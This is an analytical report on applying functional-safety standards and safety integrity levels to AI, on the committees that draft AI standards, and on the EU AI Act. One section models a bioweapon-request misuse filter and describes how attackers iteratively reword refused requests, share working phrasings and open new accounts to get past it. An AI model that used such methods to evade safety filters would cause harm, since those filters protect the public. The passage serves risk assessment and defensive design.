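Engineers can apply the existing standards to class I at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. Class III has no known solution at those levels, so it can be used only at level D. The scheme also restricts models that keep learning in service to level D.

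Engineers still have to work out the SIL separately from these usage levels, because the reactor needs the same protection whether or not anyone uses AI. The scheme is useful because it distinguishes between jobs that a general warning against AI would treat alike. Sovrano and Masetti's alarm predictor, for example, would probably be at level A2 or C, where a mistake usually has a less direct effect than at A1.

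An annex goes through the methods in IEC 61508 one by one. Many still work for AI, including configuration control, interface tests and records of data. Specifications are harder to write. A car's safety goal might be to detect every pedestrian, but someone would have to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI system but barely possible for the whole system.

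Nobody has officially classified frontier models under this scheme. Class III seems most likely for any safety-related use, because developers cannot specify in advance what the models should do in every case or explain in detail how they do it.

### Putting the SIL on a guard

Engineers could instead leave the model without a SIL and add a separate monitor. Morikawa and Matsubara call this one of the most popular safety measures. The monitor checks the model's output, or what the equipment then does, and stops the system or substitutes a safe value if something is wrong. Engineers develop the monitor to the SIL the model would otherwise have needed. They also have to show that no single fault can disable both the model and the monitor.

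For the reactor, a frontier model could run the everyday controls while the conventional sensor, controller and valve provided the protection. The valve can work even if the model behaves strangely, as long as the two share no equipment. However, the model would be at usage level C, because it affects how often the valve has to act. If it let the pressure pass the limit ten times as often as the old controls did, the valve would need to be ten times as reliable. The engineers would have to limit how often the model lets this happen or assume a pessimistic rate.

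Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more redundant AI components, each of which would detect its own faults and stop its output. They would want each component to have different inputs, or a different model, training data and development team. This would be difficult with frontier models, because their developers train on much of the same public text, so two models from different companies could easily make the same mistake.

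Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 assumes too narrow a design for AI systems. TR 5469 describes a trained model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that consults it, and suggests that engineers can often check the algorithm with existing methods. Ladkin's counterexample is a modified F-15 on which NASA tested adaptive control. A neural network adjusted the commands so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. Because the network was part of the controller, its mistakes could cause harm directly, and any safeguard had to sit between it and the control surfaces.

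This objection is weaker where it contrasts the aircraft's commands with a "prediction", because TR 5469 gives a prediction only as an example of an output. Ladkin also says that the paper is not about large language models, but the main point seems relevant to them when they work as agents. An agent that sends instructions to equipment or changes files is closer to NASA's controller than to a reference book that other software consults.

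### TS 22440 and the third edition

SC 42 and SC 65A are turning the guidance into requirements in the TS 22440 series. The entry *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, describes part 1 as requirements for engineers to use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless otherwise stated and gives specific details on machine learning. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period on its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

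The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this work. The draft scope of part 1 covers class I software. It covers class II software only in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440, and it does not cover class III.

A note to the same draft allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for a frontier model, even though the model itself had no SIL. The label would mean that the computer was unlikely to fail dangerously, but a buyer could easily think it applied to the model.

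IEC has also revised its guidance on software that is "proven in use", meaning that a company relies on the software's record in service. IEC lists new wording, explanations and examples among the changes. Ladkin had said the old guidance could hardly be applied to most software, because of the strict conditions on versions and inputs. Clearer guidance should help companies avoid bad claims, but it cannot make those conditions easier for AI developers to meet.

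### A misuse filter as a safety function

A filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon is one of the more promising places to try a safety integrity level, because it is a separate safeguard with a clear function.

For the reactor, engineers divide the tolerable accident rate by the demand rate. The filter needs one more figure, since most dangerous answers would not lead to an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

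- people who intend serious harm send 500 requests a year that the filter should block
- 1 in 1,000 of these requests would lead to an attack if the model answered
- the tolerable rate is 0.0001 attacks a year, or one in 10,000 years.

Without the filter, there would be 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 attacks a year. The highest acceptable failure probability is therefore:

0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

The filter may miss at most 2 in 10,000 dangerous requests, which is SIL 3 on the low demand scale. To support this with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test the filter on about 15,000 independent, representative dangerous requests with no misses.

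But a function that acts 500 times a year is in high demand mode, so IEC's other scale applies, which measures failures per hour. At the same failure probability, the filter would miss 500 × 0.0002 = 0.1 requests a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That is slightly too many for SIL 1, the lowest level, even though the same requirement is SIL 3 on the low demand scale. The two scales agree only for functions that act about once a year. The probability per request seems more informative here, since the filter makes a new judgement each time, but IEC did not design that scale for this kind of protection.

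The inputs are a bigger problem than the scale. The developer can count the requests its filter blocks, but many of these will come from students, researchers or people testing the filter, and the developer cannot count the dangerous requests the filter misses. The demand rate may also depend on the filter, because dangerous users will prefer a model whose filter is known to be weak.

There is little evidence about how often an answer would lead to an attack, because such attacks are very rare. If 1 in 100 answers led to an attack, instead of 1 in 1,000, the low demand scale would give SIL 4. At 1 in 100,000, it would give SIL 1. The tolerable rate is also missing. It is partly a political choice, and developers have mostly described the catastrophes they want to avoid without saying how unlikely these should be.

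### Why attackers break the calculation

Even with all these inputs, the calculation would assume that one demand tells the developer something about the next. This is reasonable for a reactor, because the pressure does not search for a weakness in the valve. An attacker does. If each attempt independently had a 0.0002 chance of getting past the filter, then 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 18% of the time:

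1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

With 10,000 attempts, the chance would be about 86%. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal and change their wording. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse and share it. For requests that use it, the failure probability may be close to 1 until the developer repairs the filter. This is a systematic failure, like the pressure limit set at 100 bar, except that people are looking for it. The repair also creates a new version of the filter, so the developer can't assume the earlier 15,000 trials still apply.

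Developers can reduce the problem by suspending accounts after several blocked requests. With ten attempts instead of 1,000, the attacker's chance of success in this example falls to about 0.2%. But an attacker may open more accounts or practise on a similar model, so the developer has to assess all the safeguards together, not just the filter. It may be more useful to measure how many hours a skilled team needs to get past them than to estimate a failure probability.

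That would be closer to security testing, which IEC mostly leaves to other standards. This division is awkward for a misuse filter, because the filter's only purpose is to counter malicious action.

The calculation works better for accidental harm. If a hospital uses a model to check drug doses, most errors will come from ordinary cases, not ones designed to fool it. The hospital could sample cases from the model's actual use, have pharmacists check the answers, and estimate how often the model misses a dangerous dose. It would need to repeat this whenever the model is updated or the mix of patients changes.

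### Capability thresholds and SILs

Frontier developers also use levels, though of a different kind. The comparison below is with the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed:

| | SIL | Capability threshold or AI safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One safety function | Usually a whole model |
| Rises when | The function has to reduce the risk by more | The model can do something more dangerous |
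| Numerical target | Yes | Mostly no |
| Main evidence | Failure data for hardware, development methods for software | Tests of what the model can do |
| Consequence | More reliable design and stricter methods | Stronger safeguards, and sometimes a decision not to release |

A capability test is more like finding out that the reactor can burst than like testing the valve. It helps identify a hazard, but does not show how often the hazard will arise or how well the safeguards must work. So a developer can't convert a "high" rating for biological weapons into SIL 3 without first doing something like the filter calculation.

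Capability thresholds are closer to the medical software classes and, like them, could put too many products in the top category as models improve. Once most new models pass the threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, that threshold no longer helps anyone decide which models need better protection.

Thresholds do have one advantage over SILs. They can lead a company to delay or cancel a release, while a SIL sets how good the protection must be for a plant the company already intends to build. The difference matters when nobody knows how to build good enough protection.

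European lawmakers also chose to grade AI without using failure rates. Sovrano and Masetti contrast the quantitative approach in IEC 61508 with the proposed AI Act, which classed systems as high-risk based on their use, for example in managing the electricity supply. A list of uses is easier for companies and regulators to apply than a probability. But it is less suited to frontier models, which can have thousands of uses, and it doesn't show how much protection is enough.

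### Should developers use numbers anyway?

In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues wanted developers to tie capability thresholds to likelihood and severity. The developer might publish its estimate of the yearly risk with and without the filter, and its reasons for each input. Even if the estimate were poor, reviewers could ask why the developer assumed 500 dangerous requests and not 5,000. Such questions are hard to ask if the developer says only that the risk is acceptable.

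Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism of AI testing is a reason not to rely on the result. Without an accepted theory connecting test scores to behaviour in use, a developer can multiply the figures correctly and still be badly wrong. Developers would also have much more freedom to choose convenient inputs than the engineers who had to pick a beta factor for duplicate controllers.

Ladkin is more optimistic about the long-term usefulness of numerical estimates. Littlewood and Rushby's method works for one specific design, and Ladkin expects progress to come from many such cases rather than from a general rule for all software. AI researchers could take the same approach, perhaps starting with a model that has a fixed task and a simple, independent guard, and finding out which failure probabilities they can support for it.

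For the misuse filter, a range would be more honest than a single SIL. In the invented example, changing only the chance that an answer leads to an attack moves the required level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer that published only the middle figure would hide that it did not know which level it needed.

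## Who drafts the standards, and what difference it makes

If a standard ever sets rules for a calculation like the one for the misuse filter, a committee will have to decide which inputs a developer must justify and what counts as evidence. Developers and people who worry about attacks would both want a say. In functional safety, a committee's membership seems to have strongly affected the methods in its standard and who checks the work. It had less effect on how much protection the standard requires, and the instructions given to the committee could matter as much as its members.

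### How people influence a draft

Every standard begins as a proposal, which sets its scope. *GEL/65/1*, BSI's web page for the British committee that follows SC 65A, lists a June 2023 proposal for requirements on functional safety and AI systems. Its title is almost the same as that of part 1 of TS 22440. The proposal stage would have been the easiest time to ask for that series to cover deliberate misuse as well.

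After countries approve a proposal, a convenor runs the working group and a project leader or editor manages the text. They can't force a clause on the group, but they influence what it discusses and which wording it starts from. In 2021, for example, Ladkin was convening an IEC team drafting rules on what companies must document when they claim to use formal methods. *Current Affairs in Standardisation* (Ladkin, 2021) describes the draft as deliberately minimal, because the convenor and most of the team disliked bloat. Ladkin had less success with IEC 61508, which kept growing despite a proposal to put new material into separate documents first.

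Taking part in drafting a standard is expensive. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, put the cost of working on the standard from Germany at about €23,000 a year, mostly for a month of a senior engineer's time and the rest for travel to international and German meetings. By December 2021 the team revising the software part had been meeting for seven years, so at that rate sending one person to every meeting would have cost an employer about €160,000. A large company can afford that far more easily than a university or a charity can.

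Countries, not companies or individuals, vote on the standards. Under the ISO and IEC rules, a draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 20 countries vote, six can stop the draft by voting against it. CEN and CENELEC have 34 members and give larger countries' votes more weight.

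An organisation that works across Europe has to win these votes country by country. In slides for a January 2026 event run by CEN and CENELEC (2026), the trade union confederation ETUC said it does not have an expert for each of the 34 national bodies. ETUC can put a formal opinion on record, but it described this right as having "limited teeth".

National committees also send written comments, which the working group has to deal with, but the group is usually judging criticism of its own text. In late 2025, JTC 21's risk management group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

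The experts do not control the finished text. In Europe they assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies, which sell the standards. Ladkin (2013) complained in *Standards for Standards* that IEC 61508 cost several thousand euros, too much for most universities, although German organisations could get German versions of the standards they needed for €400 a year. High prices probably reduce criticism of the standards, because fewer people can read them.

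### Ladkin's account of the maintenance teams

Ladkin has worked on the maintenance teams that revise IEC 61508 and on the German committees that follow it. The IEC calls everyone who works on a standard an expert, but national committees can nominate whomever they like, and nobody checks what the nominees know. Ladkin concluded in 2013 that a committee could consist entirely of people unable to judge the state of knowledge in their subject. Ladkin did not want to exclude people without that expertise, though, because generalists can be useful and someone has to understand the procedures.

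AI made the problem more obvious. A German group met every two weeks to work on TR 5469, the report on AI and functional safety. Ladkin recalls introducing many of the new specialists to NASA's experiments with neural networks in real aircraft. A few of them had known nothing about the technology a couple of years earlier. Ladkin says large companies want a place in any promising new field, so they send "placeholders" who have not yet worked with the technology.

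Ladkin also reports several cases from his own experience in which valid technical criticism never reached the drafting committee or had no effect when it did. Cybersecurity is the clearest example of how a company's interests might cause this. Some large companies had separate safety and security departments, so they argued that the standard should keep the two subjects apart. IEC 61508 also referred to only one security standard, IEC 62443, which is for industrial automation. A railway specialist objected at a conference that railways cannot fence off their equipment. Their cables run across open country, and important signalling processors sit beside the track.

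This is one participant's account, written during the dispute, and it does not name the companies. The outcome was also less one-sided than Ladkin feared, because the final draft still includes binding security requirements in the hazard analysis.

Regular members also have the advantage of time. When national committees received the draft in 2022, the software team had been meeting for almost eight years and the team for the general and hardware parts for almost five.

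People who lose an argument over a document can sometimes publish their own version of it. Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, working with the National Cyber Security Centre, replaced the IEC's report on safety and security with a local one within a year, but few critics have the support of such organizations.

### Would outside reviewers help?

Ladkin's remedy is paid peer review, modelled on how the EU reviews large research projects. The EU appoints well-known specialists as reviewers, and the project's members confirm them. The reviewers meet the team for several days each year. They can reject a piece of work, but must give reasons and say what would make a revision acceptable. For a standard, their recommendations would be binding, subject to negotiation. Ladkin also suggests that reviewers look at the original proposal and the proposed team, so that enough real specialists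 are involved from the start.

In the more modest 2019 version, three independent referees would examine the final draft for €2,000 each. The €6,000 total is about a quarter of what one committee member costs in a year. Companies with a lot at stake might try to influence the referees too, so Ladkin would publish the reviews.

Andrew Banks, another member of the mailing list Ladkin wrote to, thought the existing system already allowed for this. Anyone can join the national panel that follows a standard, and its members can comment and vote on the later drafts. The European Commission (2025) similarly told people who wanted to see JTC 21's papers that they could register with their national body and ask to take part.

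Ladkin was already a member, and the complaint was that a correct objection can lose to a majority with other interests. Open membership helps critics who have been shut out, but adding one more critic does not stop the majority from overruling a correct objection. Referees seem more worthwhile, though independent ones might be hard to find for frontier AI because many of the people who know the models best work for the companies that build them.

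### SC 42

The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, published in 2023. It sets out how an organisation should govern its AI work, much as ISO 9001 does for quality. A certificate is therefore evidence about the organisation, not about the safety of a particular model. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, covers the bodies that audit and certify these management systems.

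SC 42 held a plenary meeting in Sydney in October 2025. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend in person, so they worked from the meeting documents. These are some of the projects that ETUC listed in its November 2025 issue:

| Group | Subject | Example of current work |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Framework for reporting AI incidents |
| WG 2 | Data | Quality of output from generative AI |
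| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Guidance on risks in generative AI |
| WG 4 | Uses of AI | People and machines working as a team |
| JWG 2 | Testing | Red teaming |
| JWG 4, with SC 65A | Functional safety | TS 22440 |

No project on ETUC's list explicitly covers frontier or general-purpose models, though ETUC left out much of the purely technical work. The closest are the projects on generative AI and red teaming, and planned amendments that would add agentic AI to the basic terminology. Singapore's 2026 proposal for a standard on testing generative AI is also close. But generative AI includes simple customer service chatbots as well as frontier models, so a standard for the whole category may barely address dangerous capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

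### Who takes part in JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen drew about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, with observers from Japan and Canada.

It is hard to tell how many of the committee's members work for AI companies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also limits what members may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation, so there is no official public count of experts from frontier developers, and it is hard to find out what those developers have contributed.

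The available figures seem to conflict. According to the Commission, a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group sent its members in March 2025 shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked instead at the national committees that follow AI standards. It found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the committee in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands, as Euronews (2025) reported.

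Both could be right, since they counted different groups. The questionnaire covered the people who draft the text, while the other count covered the national committees, which help decide how each country votes. The questionnaire's results are also on the closed platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered. An "independent" might be a consultant with technology companies as clients, which is why the Observatory wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent.

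Civil society has more formal influence here than it had in the car industry's working group. EU law provides for four organisations to represent particular interests in standardisation, and all of them follow JTC 21:

- **Small Business Standards** convenes WG 2, which is writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- **ETUC** leads the Inclusiveness task group and takes part in several working groups.
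- **ANEC**, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.
- **ECOS**, which represents environmental interests, mostly monitors the work.

Others take part too, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The non-profit SaferAI attended the Copenhagen meeting through national delegations.

The EU pays for much of this. ETUC's standardisation grants average €366,000 a year, which would pay for about 16 people at Ladkin's price. That money has to cover every industry, not just AI.

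The Commission defends the role of companies because drafting needs their technical knowledge and they are the main users of the standards. It also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standards committees. Those rules require members to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to the full set of rules, but members could declare their employers and clients without anyone having to leave. The Commission replied only that someone would first have to assess how disclosing a committee's membership or documents would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

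### International text or European text

JTC 21's official scope, reproduced in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, requires it to consider adopting SC 42's standards. It also has to support EU law, policies and values. These aims can conflict, and the committee has divided its work between the two approaches:

| Led by ISO/IEC | Drafted in Europe |
|---|---|
| Logging of events in AI systems | Risk management |
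| Statistical tests of neural networks | Quality management for the AI Act |
| Evaluation of language systems | Trustworthiness framework |
| | Cybersecurity |
| | Evaluation of computer vision |

JTC 21 generally shares technical methods with ISO/IEC and writes its own text where the AI Act imposes duties on companies, though computer vision is an exception.

The committee could not reuse every existing standard. For example, the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The standard and the Act have different purposes and use "risk" in different senses. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be the company's own, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore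 manage risks to its own objectives well and still harm the people its system assesses.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. It also put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption in Europe, so companies may end up using both.

### The October 2025 shortcuts

By autumn 2025 the standards were well behind schedule. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. CEN and CENELEC had told the Council of the EU that many experts were new to drafting standards, and that reaching consensus takes time. These explanations are compatible, since a committee can have many members but too few who understand both AI and standards.

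The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, took several steps:

1. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request until JTC 21 had finished the public enquiry on the requested standards and dealt with the comments.
2. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active. These would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
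3. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if it had already won the vote at the public enquiry.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the formal vote saves time, but national bodies lose a chance to reject changes made after the enquiry.

Several project leaders objected and wanted the boards to restore the usual procedure instead of handing the text to "handpicked experts", according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, says several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the departure from normal practice was "exceptional", according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters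 say*. JTC 21's chair also took the concerns into account when preparing a plan to carry out the decisions.

The project leaders had a stake because they stood to lose control of their drafts. But the ordinary procedure could still produce results. On 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting, WG 2 unanimously agreed on its quality management draft.

The stop on new projects also delayed any European standard for frontier models. The Commission's request covers the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not its separate duties for general-purpose models.

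### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry that September, the group was concerned that the public could not read JTC 21's minutes or see whom its members represented, and that large technology companies dominated the work.

The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. The Commission has seven officials registered with JTC 21 as observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or draft. It accepted that the public has a right of access to harmonised standards, following a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, but said the right applies only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. It said that a draft has no legal effect until then, and that publishing the working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN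 and CENELEC.

People can read a draft earlier than that, because the public enquiry is open to any interested party in a member country. But the drafters have usually made the main choices by then, and the enquiry does not show who argued for those choices.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. Her decision is dated 25 November, and she announced it two days later. The case page, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives these findings:

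- The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable.
- The standards go through a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them.
- The Commission is working to increase civil society's participation.
- There was no maladministration.

The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of wrongdoing but did not endorse the secrecy. She stressed that transparency matters for any measure that plays a key role in carrying out EU law, encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The request is in the headline of her office's announcement, European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

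The review of substance partly resembles Ladkin's peer review. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission later asked for improvements to the cybersecurity draft, and its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. But the officials mainly check whether a text is clear, testable and consistent with the law. The Commission says it has no power to interfere further in the technical content, so a weak technical method could still get through.

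Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation that would add requirements on transparency and inclusivity. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to it.

### What authorship explains

The table compares the committees in this history. Full membership lists are rare, so some of the gaps are uncertain.

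| Standard or committee | Who led | Who was absent | What the text favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control specialists, with Britain's safety regulator | Probably most carmakers | Separate protection systems; acceptable risk left to others |
| IEC 61511 | The same subcommittee, with engineers from large plant operators | Unknown | Companies that use safety equipment |
| EN 50128 and EN 50129 | European railway groups | Unknown | A safety case and independent assessment |
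| ISO 26262 | Carmakers and their suppliers | Regulators and universities | Companies grading their own hazards |
| SW68, forerunner of IEC 62304 | Device makers and the FDA | Most other groups | Existing medical rules; free choice of methods |
| ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 | Rival ISO and IEC committees | Unknown | Each committee's own method |
| SC 42 | National bodies, with an American secretariat | Unclear | Terms, tests and management systems for any organisation |
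| JTC 21 | National bodies, with a small-business group convening WG 2 | Unclear, because affiliations are secret | Duties under the AI Act |

The drafters and the technology usually both changed from one standard to the next, which makes it hard to separate their effects. For example, carmakers wrote the standard for cars, so its controllability scale may reflect their interests or the fact that cars have drivers.

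Machinery is a better comparison, because two committees wrote standards for the same machines. The two standards use very different methods, but their reliability levels are fairly easy to convert from one to the other. Who wrote the standard affected how engineers do the work more than how reliable the result has to be.

The two AI standards on quality and management systems are another useful pair to compare. Their authors probably overlap. In Luxembourg, for example, a single national committee gives its members access to both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from ILNAS, the national standards body. The texts still differ on something as basic as the meaning of risk. The committees' instructions explain this difference better than their membership does, because the Commission had asked JTC 21 for a standard that supports a particular law.

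Who drafts the standards does not explain well why they tend to regulate how people work instead of what they achieve. It is hard to blame industry, because regulators helped to lead the groups behind IEC 61508 and SW68, and both standards concentrate on process. A more likely reason is that nobody knows how to measure the failure rate of most software. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, accepted in a comment reported by Euronews that regulating process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A company can follow the procedures, earn the CE mark and still sell an AI system that discriminates.

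Who drafts a standard seems to matter most for who checks the work. Railways, which already approved systems before use, required an independent assessor. Carmakers mostly went on reviewing their own work, and medical companies helped write a standard that could shorten the FDA's review. Each standard suited the relationship its drafters already had with whoever approved their products.

Frontier developers would probably also keep the choice of who tests their models. A government that wants independent testing could try to get more outsiders onto the committee, but requiring it in the committee's instructions would be safer.

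## What gives standards force, and what happens when they are late

A standard requiring independent tests would change little if developers could ignore it. Lawmakers, regulators, customers and courts can each give force to a voluntary standard. For AI, the EU has relied mainly on legislation, and in 2026 it postponed some of its most important rules partly because the standards were not ready.

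### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The most formal way to give a standard force is to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the resulting presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that a product falls short of the law. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, so each cited AI standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the AI Act.

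A regulator can also recognise a standard without new legislation, as OSHA did when it accepted S84.01 as good practice for American process plants. This can be quick, because the regulator can adopt a text that already exists. But the recognition applies only to companies the regulator supervises.

Contracts can make a standard binding without a government mandate, as when carmakers require their suppliers to follow ISO 26262. However, this works only if the customer is powerful enough to insist, and customers have little reason to ask for measures that protect only other people.

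Finally, a court or prosecutor may use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (Ladkin, 2019) describes how this works in England, where companies owe a duty of care to the people their operations might harm. For about two decades, HSE has used IEC 61508 to help decide whether to take enforcement action after an accident. Ladkin, who is not a lawyer, relies on what HSE officers have said over the years and cites no judgment in which the standard decided the outcome, so the paper is better evidence about who gets prosecuted than about how courts decide. Still, a company that expects prosecutors to consult IEC 61508 has a good reason to follow it.

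The drafters did not write the standard with courts in mind. The 2010 edition requires companies to identify hazards from malicious acts that are "reasonably foreseeable". Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges, was probably not foreseeable in 2009. Now that it exists, a company with a few centrifuges might expect a copy to reach them, or might reasonably think that no government would target them. If the company identifies such a threat, the standard only recommends that it analyse the weakness and specify security requirements, and no clause requires it to meet them. A company could therefore comply with every binding clause and still breach its legal duty of care, which includes acting on the danger.

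The law can also supply what a standard leaves out. IEC 61508 gives no acceptable level of risk, but Ladkin takes one from HSE's guidance, which is an extra one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Ladkin also points out that courts, not engineers, make the final decision on whether a company has reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Courts could give frontier AI standards force in countries that have no AI law. A court might compare a developer's tests with a published standard, even if the developer had never agreed to follow it. But courts act only after someone has been harmed. If there is no standard, they may have little to compare the developer with except its competitors.

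### Two regimes in the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses of AI that include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and serving as safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The articles are fairly general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail.

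The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires their providers to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", must also address cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

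Harmonised standards could also give these providers a presumption of conformity, but none exist. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing on the Act's timetable. None of the main JTC 21 projects that ILNAS listed in July covers general-purpose models.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills the gap. The Commission has endorsed it, and providers can rely on it to show that they comply. But EU lawmakers wrote in 2026 that such codes have "limited legal effect", since they give no presumption of conformity. The text is in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. (Recitals are the reasons that lawmakers give at the start of a law.)

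### What the code asks of frontier developers

Under the code, a provider of a model with systemic risk describes its approach in a Safety and Security Framework. This is a more formal version of the company policies that Ziosi and colleagues compared with risk management standards.

Commitment 8 of the code deals with who is responsible inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains its three measures:

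- The provider must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.
- The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- The provider must promote a healthy risk culture, so that these people take a reasoned and balanced approach.

For the filter against biological weapons requests, one manager might be responsible for the risk that a dangerous request gets through. Another team would monitor the filter's performance, auditors would check that the whole arrangement works, and the board would oversee it. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks rarely mentioned resources, an omission that the second measure also addresses.

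All this resembles the safety management requirements in IEC 61508, and the Commission's report links the measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries. However, the commitment covers organisation and does not set a limit on how often the filter may fail.

The report is also a sign that a short code needs interpretation. It came out in October 2026, 15 months after the code, and is mostly about the first measure, which most needed clarification. It includes a detailed checklist for that measure. If other commitments need equally detailed guidance, the code and its guidance could eventually be as long as a standard.

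### Where the JTC 21 drafts stand

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects related to high-risk systems, to be ready by April 2025. None was. The table matches the subjects with the main documents on ILNAS's list and gives their latest known status:

| Subject | Main document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July; cited in the Official Journal in October |
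| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry; German consultation ended on 11 November |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 for computer vision; ISO/IEC 23282 for language | In development |
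| Robustness | No separate European draft on the list; SC 42 has published the ISO/IEC 24029 series | No cited standard |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The Commission renewed its request in June 2025, with a new deadline of August 2026 according to the Council of the EU. European Parliament Research gives August 2025, probably by mistake, since that would have left only two months. The quality management standard met the August 2026 deadline. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider of a high-risk system can therefore claim a presumption of conformity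 for its quality management, but not yet for how it manages risk, checks its data or protects the system from attack.

The first deadline was never realistic. It gave JTC 21 23 months, although CEN and CENELEC took an average of 3.1 years to draft a harmonised standard of their own in 2024. Work on the risk management standard began only on 9 April 2024, about a year before the standard was due. The quality management standard took 3 years and 5 months from request to citation, less than the 4.3 years obtained by adding the average times for drafting and citation. So JTC 21 has been slow compared with its deadlines, but not compared with other European committees.

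Risk management is probably the most important of the missing standards. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". IEC 61508 also left those levels unspecified about 30 years earlier. Someone else will again have to decide how much risk is too much, and AI does not yet have a figure like the one Ladkin takes from HSE.

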